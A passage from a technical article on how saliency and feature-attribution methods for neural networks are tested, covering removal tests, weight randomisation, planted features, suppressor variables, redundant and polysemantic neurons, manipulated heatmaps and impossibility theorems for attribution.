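information in the altered image = information in the remaining pixels + information in the shape of the hole − what knowing the shape would add for someone who can already see the altered image

Only the first term on the right should affect the result. If the hole is plain grey, its shape is visible, so knowing the shape adds no information and the last term is zero. The information in the shape then fully affects the result.

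Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), hides which pixels were removed by estimating each one from its neighbours and adding a little noise. The last two terms then nearly cancel. Rong and colleagues found that retraining made little difference after this step, so ROAD skips it, which saves up to 99% of the computation and means that the original network is the one tested. ROAD also ranks methods more consistently, whether it removes the most or the least important pixels first.

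*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that ROAR and ROAD both favour blurred maps. Blurring can remove noise from a map but can't add information about the network, so a method may score higher simply because its maps are smoother.

### Randomising weights or labels

A heatmap that looks the same for a trained network and a random one can't show what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed two tests based on this idea. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones, all at once, one layer at a time, or cumulatively from the output layer back to the input. The second trains a new network on randomly assigned labels. Both tests compare the new maps with the originals.

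For a linear model, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient consists of the weights w₁ and w₂, so it changes whenever they do. Other methods are less responsive:

- **Gradients.** According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, these maps changed greatly as more layers became random. SmoothGrad also passed, although its maps turned into noisy edge drawings instead of pure noise.
- **Gradient × input.** In the same test, the outline of a bird stayed visible throughout. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found that the shape of a handwritten 3 also remained visible after training on random data.
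- **LRP.** *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* also shows that the structure of a bird survived the randomisation of several blocks of layers.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods in the original study fully passed. It also notes that maps that looked alike to people sometimes differed in a numerical comparison.

The visible outline comes partly from multiplying by the input, which leaves the black background of a handwritten digit blank whatever the weights are. The random-label test has a further weakness on such images, because a network that has memorised random labels can only tell the training images apart by their strokes, so a map that highlights the strokes isn't necessarily wrong.

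#### Class activation maps with a random output layer

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues ran the weight test on 60 brain scans with five sets of random weights. After randomising only the output layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the old and new maps, ignoring its sign:

| Method | Correlation with the original map |
|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.265 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, multi-scale | 0.280 |
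| Grad-CAM | 0.330 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.487 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.683 |
| LayerCAM | 0.920 |
| Eigen-CAM | 1.000 |

Eigen-CAM's result follows from its formula, which doesn't use the output layer. LayerCAM uses the output layer but drops negative gradients. When the output weights are random, dropping these gradients probably leaves a random half or so of the feature maps at each position, and different random halves of a large set add up to much the same picture.

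The small differences between the top methods in the table don't show which is best. When Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues randomised deeper layers, changing the set of random weights altered results for the same method by more than the better methods differed from one another. They use the test only to identify methods that hardly depend on what the network learned.

Passing the test is weak evidence that an importance map is right. A map of random numbers generated from the network's weights would also pass, because it would change completely when the weights changed.

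#### Whether the images make the test too hard

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result depends on the data as well as the method. If a photograph shows one object on a plain background, even a random network responds mostly to that object, so its map will resemble the trained network's. The paper's experiments therefore used purpose-built images containing two objects, such as a digit and a geometric shape. One network learned to name the digit, another learned to name the shape, and a third kept its random weights.

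On these images, both the gradient and guided backpropagation passed. Their maps highlighted the object that decided the label, while the random network's maps looked different.

This result is compatible with the finding by Nie and colleagues that guided backpropagation largely copies the image regardless of the class. They compared classes within one network, while the two-object test compared networks trained for different tasks. A network trained to name shapes can learn filters that barely respond to digits, in which case guided backpropagation leaves the digits out. The method can therefore show which parts of an image a network responds to without showing which parts support one class over another.

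### Planted features

A planted-feature test comes closest to checking an importance ranking against a known correct answer. The tester builds a dataset in which chosen features determine the label and everything else is noise, trains a network on it, and checks whether the importance scores pick out the chosen features. The test is fair only if the network predicts well on new examples. Otherwise, the network may not have learned to use the chosen features, as happened with the LSTM and the early box.

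Even an accurate network may not use all of the planted features. If any one of five pixels is enough to predict the label, the network might rely on only two, and a faithful map would leave out the other three. A map that highlights noise may also be correct, since the 16-feature example above shows that a model can use noise. The strictest designs control the network as well as the data, as in the experiment on an image strip that the network could not use. Others choose a task whose solution is known exactly, like the LSTM arithmetic test.

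Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) applied the design to time series in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*. They planted informative features at certain time steps in artificial data and trained recurrent networks, convolutional networks and transformers on it. They measured precision, the extent to which the highlighted features were informative, and recall, the extent to which the informative features were highlighted.

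The methods were better at finding the important times than the important features at those times. Suppose a patient's heart rate at step 50 determines the label, and the data include nine other measurements. A map that highlights all ten measurements at step 50 marks the right time, but only one of the ten highlighted values matters. Averaging the map over the measurements would hide this error.

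Ismail and colleagues found that a two-step calculation improved the maps substantially. The first step scores each time step by how much the map changes when that time step is masked. The second scores each feature in the same way, but only at the important time steps, and multiplies the two scores. Scoring time steps and features separately helps because a feature can no longer rank highly just because it stands out at an unimportant time.

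The main weakness of planted features is that artificial data are simpler than real data. A method that finds a box of raised values in random noise may fail on a heart recording, where the informative pattern could be a slight change in the interval between beats.

### Overlap with human annotation

In medicine, researchers often check whether a heatmap highlights the area that a doctor would mark. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared heatmaps from seven methods with radiologists' outlines of ten conditions, and used other radiologists' agreement with those outlines as a human benchmark.

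Grad-CAM generally located the conditions best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind the radiologists on conditions that were small or had complicated shapes. The coarse grid of a late feature map may explain much of this gap. Grad-CAM did better when the network was more confident.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' results on brain scans support that explanation. Pituitary tumours covered an average of 1.4% of the image, less than one cell of the last feature maps. The highest point of the Grad-CAM++ map fell inside the tumour in only 0.7% of cases.

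But cell size doesn't explain everything. Two other kinds of tumour, gliomas and meningiomas, covered about the same number of cells (2.5 and 3.0). To compare them, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues divided the share of the heatmap's total that fell inside the tumour by the tumour's share of the image, so a uniform map scores 1. Multi-scale SVD-Fusion CAM scored 1.73 for gliomas and 4.20 for meningiomas.

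They suspect that the network recognises gliomas partly by swelling and displaced tissue around the tumour, which the outlines exclude. If so, the low score for gliomas is a sign that the map correctly shows which areas the network uses.

#### When a faithful map should score badly

A faithful map scores badly whenever the network relied on something outside the annotation. For the chest scan classifier that relies on a hospital's printed label, a faithful map would highlight the corner with the label and miss the diseased area. A method that highlighted the middle of the lungs in every scan would score much better but hide the fault. Draelos and Carin's results show a mild version of this effect, with HiResCAM's exact maps overlapping the objects slightly less than Grad-CAM's did.

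High overlap is good evidence that a heatmap can locate disease, but it is evidence of faithfulness only if separate evidence shows that the network relied on the diseased area. In the breast MRI study, most of the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion in malignant cases, but their deletion scores differed widely.

Different measures of overlap can also rank methods differently. In photographs where the objects filled 44% of the image on average, multi-scale SVD-Fusion CAM put its highest point on the object in 94.7% of cases, more often than any other method. Its intersection over union was only 26.1%, compared with 42.8% for Grad-CAM++. A small, accurate spot covers little of a large object, so intersection over union gives broad maps higher scores.

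### Where the tests agree and conflict

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues ran four of these tests on brain scans with the same network, so the results are easy to compare.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Highest point on the tumour | Correlation after randomising the output layer (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD-Fusion CAM, multi-scale | 0.51 | 0.85 | 43% | 0.28 |
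| HiResCAM | 0.44 | 0.84 | 25% | 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.47 | 0.82 | 20% | 0.33 |
| LayerCAM | 0.49 | 0.81 | 31% | 0.92 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.56 | 0.71 | 12% | 1.00 |

All four tests rank Eigen-CAM last among these five methods, but they disagree about which is best. They conflict most clearly over LayerCAM, which found tumours better than Grad-CAM or HiResCAM even though its maps hardly depended on the output layer. Tumours look unusual, so filters may respond strongly to them whatever the network predicts. If so, LayerCAM would be useful for finding tumours but poor at explaining a diagnosis.

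The tests also disagreed in the plant disease study. Grad-CAM's maps became almost uniform when Mandal and colleagues randomised the last part of the network, so the method passed that test. It also beat the random ranking on insertion, but lost to it on deletion. Agreement among tests is more convincing as evidence that a method is bad than as evidence of which good method is best.

### Attempts to unify the measures

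Two recent papers respond to these conflicts in opposite ways. In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) look for one explanation that does well on every measure. They write ten faithfulness measures, including deletion and insertion, in a common form. Four of these measures check whether the importance scores of a group of features match the effect of removing the group, and the other six use only the order of the features. They prove that an explanation would be optimal on all ten measures if its scores matched these effects as well as possible for every choice of groups.

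The proof assumes that such an explanation exists, and often it doesn't. The earlier network's score was the larger of a and b, plus half of c. Removing c alone lowers the score by 0.5 and removing b alone changes nothing, so c has to be more important than b. But removing a and b lowers the score by 1, while removing a and c lowers it by only 0.5, so b also has to be more important than c, and no set of scores can satisfy both requirements.

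Guo and colleagues train a second network to produce the explanations. They generate maps with up to 14 existing methods, discard the ones that do badly on any of the ten measures, and train the second network to imitate the rest. As training goes on, they shift to rewarding the network for importance scores that match the effects of removing features.

They compared DeepFaith with existing methods on 12 tasks, ranking every method on each of the ten measures. DeepFaith had the best average rank on ten tasks and tied for the best on the other two. This is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because the same ten measures selected its training examples. The measures also disagreed about which method was best on the image tasks. DeepFaith's average rank there was between 2.9 and 4.4, so other methods often beat it on individual measures.

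DeepFaith also explains new inputs without using the original network. This makes it fast, but randomising the original network's weights would not change the explanations until the second network was retrained, so DeepFaith would fail the weight randomisation test.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that people should expect the measures to disagree. They prove that three well-known ones can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders:

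- Sufficiency keeps only the chosen features and records how much the score falls.
- Comprehensiveness removes the chosen features and records the same thing.
- Infidelity alters the input many times and compares the actual changes in the score with those that the attribution predicts.

In their framework, a measure consists of three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. ROAR doesn't fit, because it changes the network as well as the input. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of the explanation should determine these choices. Their example is American lenders, who must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision.

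An applicant who asks "Would you have approved me without this debt?" needs a test that removes the debt, while an auditor who asks whether the listed reasons were enough for a rejection needs one that keeps only those reasons. Both questions are reasonable, but they need separate scores.

### What to ask of a published heatmap

A reader can learn a lot from a few details that a careful paper should report:

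- **What does the heatmap explain?** It could be a class score, a probability or the difference between two classes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison in which methods that people treat as interchangeable had median rank correlations below 0.5, and notes that such methods often calculate different quantities. It recommends checking that they explain the same output, at the same level of detail, before drawing conclusions from a disagreement.
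- **How did the researchers choose the examples?** Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues state openly that their pictures show the cases where their method beat its strongest rival by the most. Other papers may do the same without mentioning it.
- **Is there a random control?** Ideally, it removes regions of the same size and shape as the heatmap does.
- **Do the results survive a different filler?** A ranking that beats the control only with black pixels may owe its success to the black pixels.
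- **Does the map change with the output layer?** If not, it can show where the network is active but not why it chose a class.
- **Did anyone choose the test after seeing the results?** Papers that report both deletion and insertion sometimes trust only the one that favours their method.

If a decision depends on one heatmap, the reader can also ask for a direct check on that image. For a chest scan, this could mean replacing the highlighted area with realistic healthy tissue, then doing the same to an area of equal size elsewhere. If only the first replacement changes the prediction, the network probably relied on something in the highlighted area.

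## Why strong activity does not prove importance

Some errors in estimating importance come from the formula used. Averaging gradients over a feature map can highlight areas that had no effect, and gradients in a recurrent network can shrink before they reach an early input. A different formula can fix the first problem and reduce the second. The problems below remain even when an analyst calculates every activation and contribution exactly.

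### Inputs that only cancel noise

Suppose one microphone picks up a signal and the hum of an air conditioner, and a second microphone picks up only the hum:

a = signal + noise

b = noise

A network has to predict a signal that is 1 or −1, equally often. Microphone a records the signal plus noise, and microphone b records only the noise. The best model is a − b, which is always right. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 3, the inputs are a = 4 and b = 3, and gradient × value gives 4 to a and −3 to b. By magnitude, b appears three quarters as important as a, although a network given only b could do no better than guess.

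Statisticians call b a suppressor variable. *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon* gives the classical definition, in which a suppressor has no correlation with the outcome but improves a regression when added to it. For example, if a has a correlation of 0.6 with the target and 0.8 with b, then a alone explains 36% of the target's variance, and a and b together explain all of it.

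Stefan Haufe and colleagues drew attention to the problem in brain imaging in 2014. Electrodes on the scalp pick up overlapping signals, so a model may put a large weight on one electrode just to clean up another. *Explainable AI needs formalization* gives the best linear model for their two-feature example. Dividing one of its weights by the other gives:

weight of b / weight of a = −(correlation between the noise in a and b) × (size of the noise in a) / (size of the noise in b)

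If b has a correlation of 0.9 with the noise in a, and that noise is ten times as large as b, the uninformative input b gets nine times the weight of the informative input a. This ratio has no upper limit. Much of the difference comes from scale, because b's small values must be multiplied by a large weight to match the noise in a. Multiplying each weight by the typical size of its input removes the scale effect. But with a signal of ±1 and noise of size 10 in a, b's typical contribution is still about 90% of a's.

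By three of the four meanings in the first section, b is important, because the output is sensitive to b, b contributes to it, and removing b lowers accuracy. If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3, setting b to its average of zero cuts the accuracy of the a − b model from 100% to about 63%. A network retrained without b would do no better, so the remove-and-retrain test would also count b as important. By the fourth meaning, information about the target, b is unimportant only when considered alone. Once a is known, b determines the answer, like the second of the two coin tosses.

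An engineer deciding whether to repair the second microphone should treat b as important, but a neuroscientist looking for the brain areas that respond to a task should not, because b would point to an area unrelated to the task.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines a feature as important if it has a statistical dependency with the target. Many popular attribution methods did poorly by that definition on linear data containing suppressors. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming and colleagues (2023) derived the scores algebraically for a two-feature problem and found that several methods could not give the suppressor a score of zero when the two features were correlated.

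Some methods, including FIRM and PATTERN, did give b a score of exactly zero, because they use the correlations in the training data as well as the model. FIRM, for example, measures how the model's average output varies with a feature's value. In the microphone example, the average output is zero whatever b is, so b scores zero.

Images can contain suppressors too. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) suggests that parts of a photograph's background could be suppressors because they capture the general lighting. A network that estimates how dark a skin mark is might subtract the brightness of the surrounding skin. A heatmap would then highlight that skin, even though it carries no information about the diagnosis by itself. The paper tested attribution methods on artificial images with nonlinear rules, where the important pixels were known. Popular methods often did no better than random maps or simple edge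 detectors.

A bad score on these benchmarks doesn't necessarily mean a method is unfaithful. The network in the microphone example computes a − b, so a method that marks b describes it correctly. The benchmarks give that method a low score because it provides information about the network when the reader wanted information about the world.

Haufe and colleagues proposed a correction for linear models that answers the second question. It replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. The microphone model's output equals the signal, so its covariance is 1 with a and 0 with b. Brain researchers still use this correction. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* applies it to connections between brain regions, and *Spatiotemporal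 Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings of brain activity. The second study takes absolute values of the results, because arbitrary choices such as the class labels can affect the signs.

The correction can mislead when the question is which inputs the network uses. If two sensors always give the same reading and the network uses only one, both have the same covariance with the output, so the unused sensor looks just as important. An analyst who wants to understand both the data and the network has to report both the corrected and uncorrected values.

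### Units that duplicate each other

Switching off units one at a time can miss the importance of units that duplicate each other, however active they are. An analyst could test groups of units instead, but the number of groups grows quickly with group size. A layer of 512 filters has 130,816 pairs and more than 22 million groups of three.

Shapley values, which Adamczewski and Park use to rank filters, don't fully solve this either. They divide the credit among duplicates, so each copy may rank low. Suppose ten identical filters add 40 points of accuracy if at least one of them is present, and an unrelated filter adds 5 points. Each of the ten gets a Shapley value of 4, so the unrelated filter ranks above them. Removing the ten lowest-ranked filters would then lower accuracy by 40 points.

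A related question is whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than the rest. Ari Morcos and colleagues tested this in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018). They measured how selective each unit was:

selectivity = (average activation for the unit's favourite class − average for the other classes) / (sum of the two averages)

A unit that averages 9 on dogs and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8, and a unit that responds equally to every class has a selectivity of 0. Morcos and colleagues then switched units off and recorded the network's accuracy. Selectivity was a poor predictor of how much accuracy fell, so a unit that responded mainly to dogs was not reliably more important than one with no obvious preference.

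They also compared networks that had learned real patterns with networks that had memorised random labels. The memorising networks lost accuracy faster as more units were removed. Networks that generalise well seem to depend less on any single unit, so removing units one at a time is least informative for the networks people most want to explain.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, the main reply, appeared the same year. It confirmed that selectivity poorly predicts how much overall accuracy falls when a unit is removed, but found that selectivity predicts harm to individual classes well. Both results can hold because a large fall in accuracy for one class barely changes overall accuracy, so the disagreement was largely about what to measure.

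In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Matthew Leavitt and Morcos trained convolutional networks to have fewer or more selective units, rather than removing those units. On the small-image dataset CIFAR-10, they cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, while training for more selectivity made networks worse. This is good evidence that a network can do without selective units, but it doesn't show that an ordinary network ignores the ones it has, since a network trained to have fewer may solve the task in another way.

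Redundancy also occurs in transformer language models. In the Anthropic study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so an analyst could still interpret them. But a test that removed them one at a time would probably have rated most of them unimportant.

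### Units with more than one meaning

Even a unit that clearly affects the output may be hard to describe. Many researchers have held that neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023). The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts to represent than neurons stores them in overlapping combinations. But according to an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series on how networks work inside, many neurons in InceptionV1's early layers clearly match simple features such as curves.

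If the cat-and-car neuron has a weight of 2 for the class "car", an activation of 5 in a photograph of a cat adds 10 to the car score. A class activation map that marks the cat's face as evidence for "car" is therefore correct. But an analyst who has seen the neuron respond to cars would be wrong to report that the network found a car in the photograph. So mixed neurons are a bigger problem for explaining what the network detected than for locating the pixels it responded to.

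One remedy is to split a polysemantic neuron according to which parts of the network activate it, as *PURE* does (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024). If some lower-level units activate the neuron for cats and others activate it for cars, an analyst can treat it as two neurons, one for each meaning.

#### The challenge of late 2026

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputed the standard view in an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who had helped establish that view partly through early work on InceptionV1, now argues that most neurons were understandable all along, and that poor tools and flaws in the network's design made the deep layers look tangled.

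The evidence comes from two kinds of network, the first of which is InceptionV1, a convolutional network. Researchers originally found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with ordinary design improvements, keeping the same size and training data, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general instead of several for different kinds of car, but these neurons didn't combine unrelated things.

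The second is Qwen3-32B, a transformer. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". In a preliminary audit, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

On this account, many apparent mixtures are chains of related meanings. One neuron in the essay first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports Cammarata's explanation that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape common to both.

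The percentages depend on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. The same neuron has one job if we describe it as detecting V shapes, and two if we describe it as detecting cats and detecting cars. A general enough description can cover almost any list of examples, so it is better to test whether the description predicts new cases. If the neuron detects V shapes, it should respond to a V in a picture with no cat or car, and respond less to a cat whose face shows no V.

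For convolutional networks, the result is strongest for a redesigned InceptionV1, so we can't assume that the deep layers of an old network are equally readable. Cammarata retrained the original design and followed its least readable neurons, which seemed to be starting to respond to related things rather than to a random mix. Even so, the essay describes the deep layers of that design as messy.

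Other researchers were divided. According to the same news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings is understood. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed overall understanding. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026), Nanda also thought it used the word "readable" too loosely. Hilton's figure doesn't directly conflict with Cammarata's, because knowing what most neurons respond to is very different from knowing how billions of connections between them produce an answer.

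In a study published in November 2026, Shone and Dunlap looked at what activates a neuron and also at what the neuron adds to the model's output, which is closer to importance. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron adds the word "John" both when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, the password-cracking program, and when it concerns who wrote the Gospel of John. The neuron has two unrelated meanings if we judge by the subject of the prompt, but only one if we judge by its effect on the output. An automated description of when the neuron activates didn't mention John, so an analyst relying on it would have missed what the neuron does.

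These findings are about transformers, and none of the evidence on either side comes from recurrent networks. In a recurrent network, even a cell with a single clear meaning, like the one for quotation marks, can be active at inputs that did not contribute to its activity.

#### Evidence that strong activations matter more

Some of the same research suggests strong activity is a useful sign of importance on average. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a transformer that sends each token (a word or word fragment) to a few specialised blocks called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. They also found that neurons had most of their influence at activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

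A strongly negative activation can therefore matter as much as a strongly positive one, which a ranking by highest activation would miss. The test also removes all the weak activations at once, so it shows that the strong ones together are nearly enough for the predictions, but not that each one is necessary. If every strong neuron had an equally strong duplicate, the test would give the same result, even though removing any one neuron would change nothing.

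Strong activations may also be too numerous to examine. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 open language models, which allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. In the model that Tigges and colleagues tested, counting an expert that is always on raised the share of active neurons kept under their rule from 7.8% to about 18%.

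The relationship looks weaker in convolutional networks. In Oikarinen and Weng's ResNet-50 experiment, the 10% of images that most activated a filter accounted for only 31% of its effect. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because one ranks neurons on a single token and the other images for a single filter. Still, the ResNet-50 result is more relevant to interpreting feature maps.

Researchers also disagree about whether neurons are the right units to analyze. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a language model's calculations as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. Sparse autoencoders are extra networks trained to separate mixed concepts. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the vectors that carry information between a transformer's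 layers, but not in the neurons. One reason given is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference.

### Heatmaps that someone has altered

A network's owner can also change what its heatmaps show. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019), Juyeon Heo and colleagues altered VGG19, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 so that the heatmaps changed radically while accuracy barely changed. The methods affected included Grad-CAM, layer-wise relevance propagation and plain gradients. The heatmaps changed across the whole validation set, and those from methods the researchers had not targeted often changed too.

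Duplicate features help explain why strong activity does not prove importance. Suppose two sensors, a and b, always give the same reading. One network outputs a, and another outputs 100a − 99b. When both sensors read 2, both networks output 2. Gradient × value gives a and b contributions of 2 and 0 in the first network, and 200 and −198 in the second. The attributions differ greatly, even though no test on ordinary data could tell the networks apart by their predictions.

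Both attributions are correct, because the networks use the sensors differently. The new heatmaps in the experiment by Heo and colleagues may likewise be accurate for the altered networks. But the experiment shows that a reassuring heatmap is weak evidence when whoever presents it also controls the network, as when a company defends a hiring model to an inspector. An inspector who could run the model would learn more by changing the inputs. In the sensor example, if a reads 2.1 while b still reads 2, the first network outputs 2.1 and the second outputs 12.

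### What attribution scores cannot settle

Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). Their result applies to an attribution method under three conditions:

- **Completeness.** The scores sum to the difference between the output for the actual input and the output for the reference, or its average over several references.
- **Linearity.** If a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.
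- **A flexible enough class of models.** The output must be able to bend between the reference and the input. Neural networks easily satisfy this.

Under these conditions, the scores can be no better than random guessing for inferring how the model behaves near the input, including whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the model ignores the feature. The theorem also applies to practical tasks that depend on these inferences, such as telling a rejected applicant what to change.

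Three tiny networks with one input show how this happens. The reference is 0 and the actual input is 1.

| Network | Attribution of x | Output when x = 1 | Output when x = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 2 × ReLU(x) − 2 × ReLU(x − 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 × ReLU(x) − 6 × ReLU(x − 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

Each output goes from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input, so completeness requires every attribution to be 1. But raising x slightly raises the first output, leaves the second unchanged and lowers the third. The attribution alone therefore cannot distinguish the three networks. A model with more features can add up one such curve for each, which makes every feature's attribution ambiguous in the same way.

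The theorem directly covers integrated gradients and Shapley values, which meet its conditions. It also bears on the hidden-layer version of integrated gradients, called conductance, which can't guarantee a correct answer about what a small change to a hidden unit would do.

DeepLIFT fits the theorem less clearly, because it can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. But its scores also sum to the change in output, and it gives a score of 1 for all three networks in the table.

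Other common methods violate at least one of the theorem's conditions. Plain gradients don't sum to the change in output, and neither do the effects of removing features one at a time. Grad-CAM also applies a ReLU to its heatmap, so it is neither complete nor linear. Violating a condition doesn't make a method accurate, since a map of random numbers would violate them too. Gradients give the correct values for the three networks (1, 0 and −2) because the question was about a small change. They would be wrong about a large change, such as x falling from 1 to 0 in the second network, where the output would also drop from 1 to 0 although the gradient at x = 1 is zero.

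The theorem is about what can happen among all the models in a class. Integrated gradients may still do better than guessing on some trained networks, and many networks may bend less sharply than the third one in the table. But an analyst usually can't tell from the scores whether a given network is one of these, and so can't assume that it is.

Bilodeau and colleagues also suggest avoiding the problem by asking a narrower question and testing it directly. To find out whether a slightly higher x would raise the output, an analyst can raise x slightly and run the network again. One extra run distinguishes all three networks. One run could also show whether a patient monitor's alarm would still have sounded if the heart rate had been ten beats lower during the last minute. Each answer applies only to the change tested, so a question about many features or many sizes of change takes many runs.

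An analyst also can't use a direct test to answer a question about the data. Changing b in the microphone example would show that the output depends on b. To learn that b alone contains no information about the signal, the analyst has to compare recordings of b with the signal, which doesn't require the network.
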